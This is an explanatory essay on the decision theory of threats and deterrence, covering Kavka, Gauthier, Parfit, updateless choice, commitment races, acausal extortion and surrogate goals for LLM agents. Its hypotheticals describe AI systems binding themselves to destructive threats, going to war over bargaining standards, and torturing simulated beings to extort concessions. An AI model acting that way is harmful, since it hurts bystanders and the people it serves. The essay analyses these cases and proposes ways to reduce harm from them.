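The philosophical debate about such threats grew out of the Cold War. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation whose only reliable protection against nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. It can't safely bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

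Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, and the intention would very probably work. The punishment would do great harm, though not much more than the offence. If the offence occurred, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to punish. The country in the constructed example doesn't quite fit, because its retaliation does five times as much harm as the attack. It would fit if retaliation caused a loss of 100 and still reduced the chance of attack to 1%. The expected loss with the commitment would then be only 2.

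Kavka assumes that when enough harm and injustice are at stake, one should do whatever has the highest expected utility, as long as this involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. On this assumption, the defender should intend to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong. This conflicts with a principle that most moral philosophers have taken for granted, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. For example, we think a man who plans a murder is just as bad if his victim dies of a heart attack first. Kavka replies that intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also changes what other people do. If it succeeds, the defender never has to retaliate.

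Kavka then argues that a rational and good person couldn't form this intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. To protect people, she would have to make herself worse, perhaps through re-education that might teach her to value revenge above innocent lives. Strategists had already considered giving control of the weapons to vengeful people or automatic machines, and Kavka adds that a corrupted future self could serve the same purpose. He admits that the attempt might fail, but argues that she could bluff in the meantime and that, with so much at stake, even a small chance of success would be worth having.

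An updateless agent can intend to retaliate without changing her values, because retaliating is part of the best policy from her prior standpoint. But she is then already prepared to kill innocent people when it will do no good, a trait that Kavka's defender would have to corrupt herself to acquire.

### Whether a rational threat makes retaliation rational

Anthony Kenny, whom Dworkin (1985) discusses in *Nuclear Intentions*, reasoned that because using nuclear weapons is wrong, intending to use them is wrong too. In 1984, Gauthier argued in the other direction, from the intention to the act. As MacIntosh (1991) reconstructs the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*, intending to retaliate is rational because forming that intention best serves the defender's aims, and since nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, retaliating must be rational as well. Gauthier supported this with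 the standard he also used in *Morals by Agreement*, that acting on a disposition is rational if acquiring it was.

The philosopher Mark Vorobej objected that retaliation fails this standard too. In the constructed example, the disposition to retaliate is better by 4 before the attack. After the attack, the disposition not to retaliate is better by 500, so an agent who adopts the best disposition available will switch to it. Attackers can foresee this, so the threat won't deter them. Gauthier held that the agent had already allowed for the chance of failure when she chose her disposition, so she shouldn't count it again. MacIntosh finds this unconvincing, because deterrence was still possible when she chose, but after the attack only the harm of retaliating remains.

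Vorobej's objection doesn't apply to a follower of UDT, who never chooses her policy afresh. But she still needs a reason to keep judging from her prior standpoint after the attack, when she knows the threat has failed.

MacIntosh thinks retaliation can be rational for a different reason. The defender's present aims are best served if she comes to want to retaliate if she is attacked, so she should change her preferences accordingly. Retaliating will then satisfy the preferences she has. Brams and Kilgour, who use game theory to study deterrence, say Gauthier's calculation is sensible only if precommitments guarantee retaliation.

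The philosopher David Lewis agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sees no inconsistency, since forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts. He considers an officer who protects his country by becoming ready to massacre innocent people partly good and partly evil, and sees no need for an overall verdict.

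An updateless agent can't separate these judgements, because she evaluates the act as part of the policy. If retaliating is wrong by her theory, the policy that requires it is wrong too. Someone who shares Lewis's view would refuse to retaliate when the time came unless she had bound herself or acquired a desire for revenge, so an attacker who knew her view would want to know whether she had done either.

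Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues against Gauthier's view that acts are rational if they come from a disposition that it was useful to have. He adapts a case from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it and knows what it does, realises that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them. The beatings achieve nothing, because the robber is already convinced. Taking the drug was rational, but Gauthier's view implies that the beatings are rational too, which Parfit finds hard to believe.

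The updateless rule doesn't imply this. If the man could take the drug and still be gentle with his children, that would be the better policy, because the robber responds to the drug and not to a forecast of the beatings. The same reasoning applies to bombing civilians. If an attacker would be equally afraid of a country that has the weapons but would never use them on civilians, an updateless agent has no reason to use them on civilians.

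Gauthier also argued that a defender who thought retaliation irrational would be unable to intend it, so it is better for her to believe it is rational. Parfit answers that this gives her a practical reason to acquire the belief but no evidence that it is true. She would also find it hard to persuade herself that a pointless and suicidal act was rational merely because it would be useful to think so.

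### Gauthier's change of mind

By 1994, Gauthier had concluded that his earlier defence of deterrence was probably mistaken. His new example concerns two farmers who share a lane. One threatens to let it fall into disrepair if the other stops helping to maintain it. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first farmer without a usable lane, which is worse for him than maintaining it alone. Gauthier thought that the first farmer can't rationally carry out the threat, because he would have done better never to make it. By contrast, someone like the hitchhiker can rationally keep his promise, because he has already benefited from making it.

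But Gauthier allowed an exception for general policies. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money by doing so on a particular occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose the chances in the constructed deterrence example are annual. Over a century, the country can expect ten attacks without the commitment, for a total loss of 1,000. With it, the country can expect one attack and one retaliation, for a total loss of 600. If the country's aims include the bystanders' welfare, as Gauthier's account allows, then retaliating once still leaves things better than if it had never had the policy, but this isn't true for a country that makes a single threat that fails.

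Parfit thinks past benefits aren't a good enough reason to carry out a threat. He sees some appeal in feeling bound by a promise that has already brought benefits, but little sense in accepting a disaster because a disposition was once useful. A century of peace doesn't make killing the bystanders any more useful if the attackers have destroyed the country and it will never have to deter anyone again.

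Carlsmith imagines that you could retaliate against an alien invasion by pressing a button that destroys the world. The aliens want to conquer the world intact, and will leave you alone if they predict that you would press the button. They predict that you won't, and they invade. You can no longer prevent the invasion, and life under the aliens would be better than death but much worse than freedom.

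Suppose freedom is worth 0, enslavement −60 and death −100, and the aliens' forecasts are wrong with probability e, whichever policy you have. Pressing is then worth −100e as a policy and not pressing is worth −60(1 − e), so under the updateless rule you should press if e is below 37.5%. If the forecasts are right 90% of the time, pressing is worth −10 and not pressing −54. But pressing kills everyone on Earth, all of whom you can causally affect, to deter a decision that you can't. It also breaks the principle of guaranteed payoffs, under which an agent who knows what each option will bring should take the best one. Carlsmith notes that leaders with nuclear weapons really do face this conflict.

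### Whether anyone would know that retaliation was useless

Lewis thought that real nuclear deterrence was different. After a large attack, a commander would know little about what had survived, which enemy weapons remained, or whether a counterattack might stop the war, so he could never be sure that retaliating would achieve nothing but revenge. In the constructed example, if retaliating had a 30% chance of preventing the loss of another 2,000 lives at home, it would save 600 lives in expectation, which is more than the 500 bystanders' lives it would take. A follower of CDT who weighed everyone's lives equally would then retaliate too, and there would be no paradox.

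Vengeance for a Soviet attack would mostly fall on people who had never chosen it, including many who obeyed their government out of fear. Lewis therefore recommended intending only counterattacks that it would be right to launch, and thought these were frightening enough to deter anyone. Kenny and Kavka suggested that these lesser threats work only because the threat of all-out retaliation backs them up. Lewis replied that an enemy could never be sure what the defender intended, and that a defender could look dangerous without intending pointless slaughter.

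This claim about what deters real attackers may be wrong. If it is right, the updateless rule does not support the worst threats, because a milder policy prevents about as many attacks and harms fewer bystanders when deterrence fails.

### Punishing people here to influence someone far away

The two sides in nuclear deterrence can affect each other, but the two agents in one hypothetical case cannot. They live so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them, though each can work out something about how the other thinks. The first agent may build factories that would cause 100 units of suffering to people in its own region. It also admires the way of life of a small community near the second agent. The second agent adopts a policy of inflicting 60 units of harm on that community if she concludes that the first has built the factories.

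She cannot causally affect the distant agent or the people in its factories, but she can affect the community, whose members have never heard of the factories. The dead in a nuclear retaliation may at least include the leaders who ordered the attack, but here only innocent people suffer the punishment.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the distant agent would build the factories if it expected no punishment, and a 50% chance that it understands her policy and cares enough about the community to be deterred. She can't see what it does, so she relies on her forecasts, which are right 90% of the time.

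| Policy | Chance of factories | Chance she punishes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | 0.50 | 0 | 50 |
| Punish if she concludes it built them | 0.25 | 0.30 | 25 + 18 = 43 |

With these figures, the updateless rule recommends punishing. In a quarter of the cases where she punishes, the distant agent has built nothing, and she harms the community because of a forecast she will never learn was mistaken. If the chance that the distant agent responds to her policy is only 20%, the expected loss from punishing rises to about 65, and never punishing is better. The two policies have the same expected loss when that chance is about 41%, which is a high probability to assume for an agent she has never observed.

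Bluffing wouldn't help her, because the distant agent responds to its model of what she would really do. It may be better to offer a reward. If she can help the community flourish without giving up much, and would do so only if she concluded that there were no factories, the distant agent might hold back to secure that help. Then nobody near her would have to suffer for a decision they had no part in.

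### Commitment races

The distant agent can choose a policy as well. If it will build the factories whatever she does, and she can predict this, her threat won't deter it and she has no reason to make one. Each agent would like the other to adapt. Updateless choice doesn't determine which of them will, because "never build, always punish" and "always build, never punish" can both be stable, meaning that neither agent would gain by changing its policy alone.

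Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what happens when each side tries to make the other adapt to it. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation arose. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. They gain by committing before they learn what others have committed to.

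His example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Suppose each driver gets 10 for winning, −20 for losing, −100 for a crash, and 0 if both swerve. Suppose also that a driver can't see the other, but expects her to swerve unless she has thrown out her wheel. The driver should then throw out her own wheel if the chance that the other has done so is less than one in nine. If both drivers put that chance at 5%, both throw out their wheels and crash, harming any passengers, who had no part in the commitment.

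In such a race, it matters what each agent knows when it commits, not what time it commits. An agent that keeps thinking may discover the other's commitment and feel compelled to adapt to it. Kokotajlo says this pressures agents to become updateless early, which is like making many commitments at once, before they have thought carefully about what those commitments will require.

Two sides can also end up in conflict while both are trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies severely, then meet years later and go to war because they define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

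These standards can clash. In a constructed example, two systems are dividing a territory, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. One system benefits equally from every part of the territory, while the other has no use for more than half of it. The Nash solution gives each system half. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives two thirds to the system that can use all of it, so that both systems get two thirds of their best possible result. If that system insists on two thirds and the other insists on half, their demands add up to seven sixths of the territory. Each system then regards the other as a bully and punishes it, which harms the people who live in the territory.

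### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Kokotajlo argues that agents clever enough to foresee the disaster could still make such commitments, because the race pushes them to commit before they have done the thinking that would reveal it. They would all be better off if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others.

Another objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems might be different, because they could bind themselves simply by changing their own code, and others might find their commitments easier to verify. Some might also be too powerful for their victims to punish. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. He is glad that she couldn't bind herself to do it, and that he couldn't bind himself to updateless choice when he first heard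 of it and resolved to follow it. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

More optimistic people point out that societies function even though humans are bad at dealing with threats. Many families would pay a ransom, for example, but governments keep kidnapping rare in most countries. A cautious agent could put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until it had found a good way to bargain, and it could learn from the customs people have used to settle disputes. If enough agents refuse to give in to bullies, bullying mostly leads to damaging fights, so fewer agents will commit to it.

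But a bully can reason in the same way about refusing to compromise. If it committed early, expecting most others to give in, it will carry out its threats against those who don't, even though this gains it nothing. An agent that never gives in can't be exploited by threats, but it and the people around it can still get hurt. AI systems that learn about bargaining from humans may also copy human mistakes. The optimists have good reasons to think such fights would be uncommon, but those reasons don't rule out a few very destructive ones.

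### Delaying commitments

One proposed remedy is a delay before commitments become binding. The parties would register their commitments with an institution that everyone recognises, such as an international body or a shared computer network. Each commitment would remain tentative for a fixed period, during which the party that made it would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. Nobody else could read the decision until the period ended. A party whose period ended later could make its decision depend on the earlier party's, but not the other way round.

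In the game of chicken, suppose that one driver registers a commitment not to swerve, and the other registers the same commitment a second later, before hearing of the first. If commitments become binding only after a minute, both drivers have time to notice the conflict. The later driver can withdraw if the earlier one doesn't, so she loses 20 instead of 100. An extra rule would let them bargain. For example, both could stop, with the later driver admitting defeat and paying the earlier one 1. The earlier driver then gets 11 instead of 10, and the later one loses 1 instead of 20.

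The delay doesn't remove the advantage of going first, so parties would still race to register. The later driver might also refuse to withdraw, gambling that the earlier one will back down. Parties could make binding commitments elsewhere, and those who already profit from ruthless threats would have little reason to join. A party could also bypass the sealing by having a trusted go-between submit its decision, which would make its announced intentions credible before the delay ended.

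The delay also doesn't protect the bystanders in the deterrence example. Two countries could use it to make sure their commitments were compatible and still threaten each other's civilians. Agents who can't communicate have no common institution to register with. The agent who threatens the nearby community could wait before committing, but she couldn't know whether the distant agent was waiting too.

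## Answering threats when someone else will be hurt

The target of a threat can choose a policy too. A threatener who can foresee the target's answer and only wants to be paid gains nothing by threatening someone who would always refuse. Updateless theories therefore tend to recommend refusing, even after a threat has been made and refusing will only make things worse. The shipping company that never pays ransoms follows such a policy, and its sailors suffer the consequences.

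### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case they call counterfactual blackmail. An AI system has grown rich by trading shares. An honest researcher who is excellent at predicting AI systems gets hold of its source code. She has written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing her and the system at least $150 million each. Once she releases it, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the system can stop it only by sending her $100 million. She hates risk, so she releases the virus only if she is quite sure that the system will pay.

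Once the virus is out, a follower of CDT pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases the virus. An updateless system compares policies instead. A policy of paying loses $100 million, while a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus. The agent's policy therefore determines whether the virus is released, whereas in the termite letter it had no effect on whether the house had termites.

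The policy has to cover the situation in which the virus is already out, because the researcher considers that situation when she makes her forecast. If she sometimes gets it wrong, the system may actually face it. Suppose she is right with probability p, whatever the system's policy is. A policy of paying then loses an average of $100p million, and a policy of refusing loses $150(1 − p) million, so refusing is better when p is above 0.6. If p is 0.9, paying loses $90 million on average and refusing loses $15 million.

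Soares and Fallenstein count only the losses of the system and the researcher, but a market crash would also hurt savers and workers who had nothing to do with the demand. The system could still protect them by paying, but it can no longer affect the researcher's decision to release the virus. If p is 0.9 and the system cares about the savers' and workers' losses as much as its own, refusing is the worse policy when a crash would cost them more than $750 million.

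A second version shows that choosing policies isn't always enough. The researcher has the system's original source code, and the system can rewrite itself after she takes the code but before she decides whether to release the virus. A system that follows CDT has no reason to change, like the agent who could rewrite herself only after being copied. If it is certain that the program the researcher is studying would not rewrite itself, it would even pay $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser, since a refuser would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. A system that follows UDT rewrites itself to refuse, and the researcher foresees this from the original code and leaves the system alone.

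Refusing helps only if the threatener's decision depends on the answer she expects. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can read each other's source code and finds no obvious winner. As in a commitment race, each wants the other to adapt, and being better at prediction could even be a disadvantage.

Some reasons for refusing to give in don't depend on updateless choice. Giving in can encourage others to make threats, so it may cost far more than the sum demanded. A follower of CDT who expects more threats may refuse for this reason. CDT and updateless theories disagree when nobody else will learn whether the decider gave in.

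### When hostages bear the loss

In a hypothetical example, a government must decide how to respond to kidnappers. If its policy is to give in, it can expect 0.5 kidnappings a year, each costing 10 in ransom. If its policy is to refuse, it can expect 0.02 a year, each doing the hostages harm valued at 100. The last row of the table shows what happens if kidnappers respond less to the policy.

| Policy | Kidnappings a year | Loss each time | Expected loss | Who bears it |
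|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give in | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | taxpayers |
| Refuse | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | hostages |
| Refuse, with less effect on kidnappers | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | hostages |

The updateless rule recommends refusing for the first two rows and giving in for the last. Refusing to pay makes a kidnapping ten times as bad, so a policy of refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than nine in ten kidnappings.

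As with the sailors, the government can causally affect the hostages but not the kidnappers' decision to take them. The policy also protects people whom kidnappers would otherwise have taken, but nobody knows who they are.

A government could also pay some of the time. Suppose kidnappers gain 10 from a ransom and lose 5 if they get nothing. If the government pays in 30% of cases, chosen at random, their expected gain is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so anyone who only wants money still has no reason to try. When a kidnapping happens anyway, the average loss is 73 instead of 100. At 0.1 kidnappings a year, the expected annual loss falls from 10 to 7.3, which is still worse than giving in. The government would also have to draw lots over people's lives, and kidnappers would have to believe that it did.

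Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to study when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate. The United States adopted its policy of refusing almost by accident, when a president's answer about one crisis became a general policy. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) recounts that in 1973 a reporter asked the president about diplomats whom terrorists were holding in Sudan, and he answered that the government would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard this on the news and murdered two Americans and a Belgian official a few hours later.

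A RAND study in the 1970s found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and later political kidnappings. One explanation is that kidnappers gain publicity and cause alarm even if nobody meets their demands. RAND's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* reviews 45 years of kidnappings and reports that more recent research also casts doubt on whether refusing concessions deters kidnappers, though one study suggests it does.

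The think tank New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens kidnappers take. Its paper *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counts 225 American hostages since 2001, compared with 148 from Italy, 143 from France and 137 from the United Kingdom. The United States has about five times as many people as Italy, so these totals don't show that refusing to pay has no effect. A proper comparison would account for how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places.

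The best evidence for refusing comes from Brandt, George and Sandler, in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared groups of countries that make concessions more or less often, and estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. This effect is large but far smaller than the constructed example requires. If giving in leads to 87% more kidnappings, refusing is the better policy only if a refused kidnapping is less than 1.87 times as bad as one that ends in payment.

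The real difference may be larger than that. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, jihadist groups freed eight in ten of their hostages from the European Union but only one in four Americans. If this gap is due only to the policies, 75 hostages would not go free for every 100 kidnappings under a policy of refusing. Giving in would lead to up to 187 kidnappings, but only about 37 hostages would not go free.

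This rough calculation leaves out important factors. Jihadist groups may treat Americans worse for reasons unrelated to ransoms, and they can spend ransoms on killing other people, although New America estimates that ransoms made up at most 4% of ISIS's income in 2014. Even so, the calculation shows that a policy can deter many kidnappings and still do more harm than good. An updateless agent has no general reason to refuse threats, and should give in if too many threateners would ignore its refusal.

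### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent who refuses threats still wants to accept good offers, and the two can be hard to tell apart. A comment on *Duller blackmail definitions* describes a seller who values an object at £9 and a buyer who values it at £1,000, so a trade gives them £991 of gains to divide. Blackmail has the same structure, since embarrassing letters may be worth little to the blackmailer and a great deal to the victim, and both would then rather agree on a price than have no deal.

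One way to distinguish blackmail from trade is to ask what would have happened by default. A trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while a blackmailer threatens to leave the victim worse off. But *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* points out that once someone has made a demand, the default can no longer happen, and the payoffs alone don't reveal what it was. Without a default, refraining from any harm could pass for a favour, including the "charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

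In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), the legal scholar Einer Elhauge proposes a more precise test. He argues that a threat is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the threatened act would not happen if nobody could make the threat. A bank's warning that it will repossess a borrower's house usually isn't contrived, because the bank would want to repossess the house even if it couldn't warn her. The researcher's threat to release the virus is contrived, since she would never have released it if she couldn't demand money.

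Although Elhauge is writing about law, this test suits updateless reasoning well. A policy of refusing can prevent contrived threats, because the threatener has no other reason to do the harm, but it can't stop the bank from repossessing the house. We can't use the test to decide whether a threat is wrong, though. The state might fine people who don't help in an emergency only to make them help, and most people are better off under such a law.

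The distinction is harder to accept when others are already suffering. *I ignore all threats of blackmail* describes an AI that creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and offers to stop for good in return for a concession. If the AI started because it enjoys torture, an updateless agent should accept, because refusing would not have prevented the torture. If it started in order to extract the concession, the agent should refuse. The beings suffer equally in both cases, and accepting would save them.

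She may not know which kind of AI she is facing. Suppose she must pay 10 to stop the torture, and letting it continue is as bad as losing 100. Suppose also that, among the AIs that would do this to someone who pays, a share t want only the payment and would leave a refuser alone. A policy of paying loses 10 each time, and a policy of refusing loses 100 × (1 − t) on average. Refusing is better only if t is above 90%.

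If the torture begins even though everyone knows she refuses, the AI probably enjoys it or has made a mistake. An agent who updates on this would accept. An updateless agent with a t above 90% still refuses, because if her policy were to accept in this situation, all the AIs that want payment would start making threats again. If the AI has made a mistake, the beings suffer because of it, but making an exception for mistakes would give others a reason to fake them.

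### Extortion without causal contact

Some people have wondered whether extortion could work between agents who can never causally affect each other, like the two in the factory case. The threatener might punish people the target can't causally affect, and by obeying, the target might harm people the threatener can't causally affect.

This would require several unlikely things at once. Each agent would need a model of the other accurate enough to predict what it would really do. The threatener would have to gain from carrying out the threat, not just from the target believing it. There would also have to be no equally likely threatener who demands the opposite.

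The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. It is named after the LessWrong user who posted it in 2010. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that the threat doesn't work on humans, and quotes a 2014 statement by Yudkowsky. He first argues that punishment would come too late to influence anyone's choice, so under CDT the AI wouldn't spend resources on it.

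Yudkowsky rejects CDT and doesn't rest his case on it. But even under theories that recommend cooperating with a copy, the agents need to know a great deal about each other. An extortionist does best if people believe its threat and obey, and it never spends anything on punishment. It has a reason to punish only if people can tell whether it would. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth knew enough to become a target of this kind, even if they tried.

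Suppose an extortionist gains G if someone obeys, and expects to lose K by adopting a policy of punishing people. The policy is worthwhile only if d × G is greater than K, where d is how much more likely someone is to obey because the policy is real. A person who can't tell a real policy from a pretended one behaves the same way in both cases. For that person d is zero, even if they vaguely imagine a powerful AI, so punishing is a waste however large G is.

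Rival threateners weaken the case further. Someone who can imagine an AI that demands one thing can just as easily imagine one that demands the opposite, like No-mega in the mugging. If opposing demands leave people with no reason to obey, no extortionist gains by punishing them, though some readers worry that they would then be punished whatever they did. An agent that hurt people anyway would be a sadist, and obeying an extortionist would not protect them from it.

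*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reports that about once a month, a new user writes to LessWrong's moderators or posts there because they are afraid of acausal threats. More argument rarely reassures them, since they tend to look for a case nobody has addressed. The post suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends and, if the worry lasts, help from a therapist or doctor. Its author knows roughly a hundred people who take cooperation without causal contact seriously and are not worried about extortion.

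If all the conditions were met, perhaps between advanced AI systems, the arguments about human ignorance would no longer apply. One commenter on the post accepts that such extortion probably doesn't work on humans but is quite worried about what happens after people develop advanced AI. A target in that situation would face the same choice as the government with the hostages, but would have to estimate the effects of refusing by reasoning about agents it could never observe. If it refused and the threatener carried out the threat anyway, the people near the threatener would suffer.

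An updateless agent may also have a reason not to make such threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice can destroy all of Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and demands $1,000. Suppose Bob gives in 90% of the time and Alice carries out the threat when he doesn't. On average, she gains 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $500 = $850, and he loses 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,900. Someone with an equal chance of being Alice or Bob would therefore expect to lose $525. If Alice's decision is closely linked to the decisions of others who might threaten her, then under the updateless rule she should not threaten Bob, even once she knows that she is the one who can make the threat.

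*Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes at length from the work of Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who thinks that people focus too much on threats between two isolated agents. In the usual stories, each civilisation simulates the other in detail. Critch argues that reasoning about each other with short arguments or proofs would take much less computation. A civilisation could then consider what many others would value or tolerate, and many of them could reward it at once.

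Critch expects these civilisations to form a kind of society with shared norms. Each would have some influence over those norms, for instance by refusing to take part in certain kinds of trade. The reasoning would resemble ordinary moral philosophy more than a negotiation with a blackmailer. Critch mainly suggests that widely shared norms would protect boundaries, so that a civilisation would need others' consent before interfering with them. If so, a civilisation that hurt its own people to satisfy a distant extortionist would probably be misjudging what most other civilisations wanted.

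This is a reason to doubt that extortionists would dominate such a society, but it doesn't prove that they wouldn't. Very powerful agents might have little to fear from others, and so little reason to respect weaker ones. Critch also accepts that people often break norms that most of them endorse, and suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically follow such norms either.

### Making threats less harmful

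Some researchers are looking for ways to reduce the damage from threats that are carried out. One approach is surrogate goals, which Oesterheld first proposed in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

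Before any threat arrives, Bob can make the agent also care about stopping Alice from burning $100, exactly as much as it cares about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn $100 instead, and she is no worse off, because this would cost her the same and the agent is just as likely to give in. If the agent refuses, she burns her money and nobody attacks Bob.

The same method could protect bystanders. Suppose an extortionist threatens to cut off a hospital's power, and the hospital's AI system has a surrogate goal of stopping him from burning money. If he threatens to burn money instead and the system refuses, no patient gets hurt. In the hostage example, if refusing draws threats at a rate of 0.1 and half of the threateners switch to a harmless threat, the expected loss from refusing falls from 10 to 5, the same as from giving in.

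Alice will switch to threatening to burn money only if she believes the agent cares about that as much as it cares about the original threat. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, but this could lead to more advertisements if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios. Just explaining the goal in a prompt worked much worse than the best methods. One of the best methods trained the model to answer surrogate threats the same way as ordinary ones. Another had the model identify a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and then answer the translation without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because a model that knows the threat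 is harmless may be less willing to give in. This method also had the fewest side effects in other situations.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a representative, who either sends the army to demand the desert or holds back. If both representatives send armies, the countries go to war.

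The countries don't know what their representatives will do, but they can agree on new instructions that forbid both representatives from raising an army. Each representative can still demand the desert by sending only the country's leader, but must treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. In each cell of the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| Who demands the desert | Original game | New game, as the representatives score it | New game, real result |
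|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bobbesia only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same scores in both games, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, the game's only symmetric equilibrium, there is a 1 in 16 chance of a clash, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Even without knowing these probabilities, the countries can see that neither will be worse off.

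Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions depend on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed rival.

The improvement also fails if a representative starts to base decisions on the real results. Suppose Aliceland's representative realises that a clash is harmless. Demanding the desert is then better for Aliceland whatever Bobbesia does. If Bobbesia's representative foresees this but still treats a clash as war, she holds back, and Aliceland always gets 2 while Bobbesia gets nothing. A country that expects this has good reason not to take part.

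A central problem in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda is that parties might demand more because they expect an agreement to protect them from the consequences. One possible solution is for each party to join only if the others will make the same demands as they would if it stayed out. But the parties would need some way to check this, and those who stay outside the agreement might still bargain harder against those who join.

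Parties can also disagree about which improvement to use, which could recreate the original conflict. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party could accept whichever improvement the others propose, since it will still do better than with none. Early commitments can be another obstacle, because an AI system that has promised to carry out certain threats, or that must never change its goals, may be unable to accept a harmless substitute later.

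Another method does not change the parties' goals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that bargain as they otherwise would, but switch to an outcome that is better for both if they fail to agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines one AI system that insists on half of something and another that demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep those demands but agree to fight without the device if talks fail, which would make their conflict less destructive.

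A safe improvement may not remove all the harm. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply the idea to a game of chicken in which a crash costs each driver 9. Each driver first writes down whether they would swerve, and the two have agreed in advance what to do for each pair of answers. If neither would swerve, they draw lots between crashing and both swerving, so that each loses 2 on average. With the payoffs in this example, the draw still leads to a crash five times in twelve, which would also hurt any passengers.

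The guarantee also covers only the parties to the agreement. In a constructed example, two firms would each lose 3 if they sabotaged each other's factories. They agree that both will dump waste near a village whenever they would otherwise have sabotaged each other, and neither firm loses anything by dumping. This is a safe Pareto improvement for the firms, but it leaves the villagers worse off. The agreement would be safe for the villagers too only if the firms had to count them as a party that must not end up worse off.

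## Deciding whether following through is rational

Refusing to pay kidnappers may be a government's best policy, even if the government later faces a kidnapping in which paying would free the hostages and refusing would achieve nothing. Supporters and critics of updateless choice can agree that the policy was worth adopting, but they disagree about whether that makes it rational to refuse now.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

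The philosopher William MacAskill defends the principle of guaranteed payoffs in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Under this principle, an agent who is certain of both the state of the world and the result of each option should choose the option with the highest utility. She doesn't need to calculate expected utilities, because she has no uncertainty to average over. A follower of UDT who pays Omega after tails breaks this principle, so paying is irrational by MacAskill's standard.

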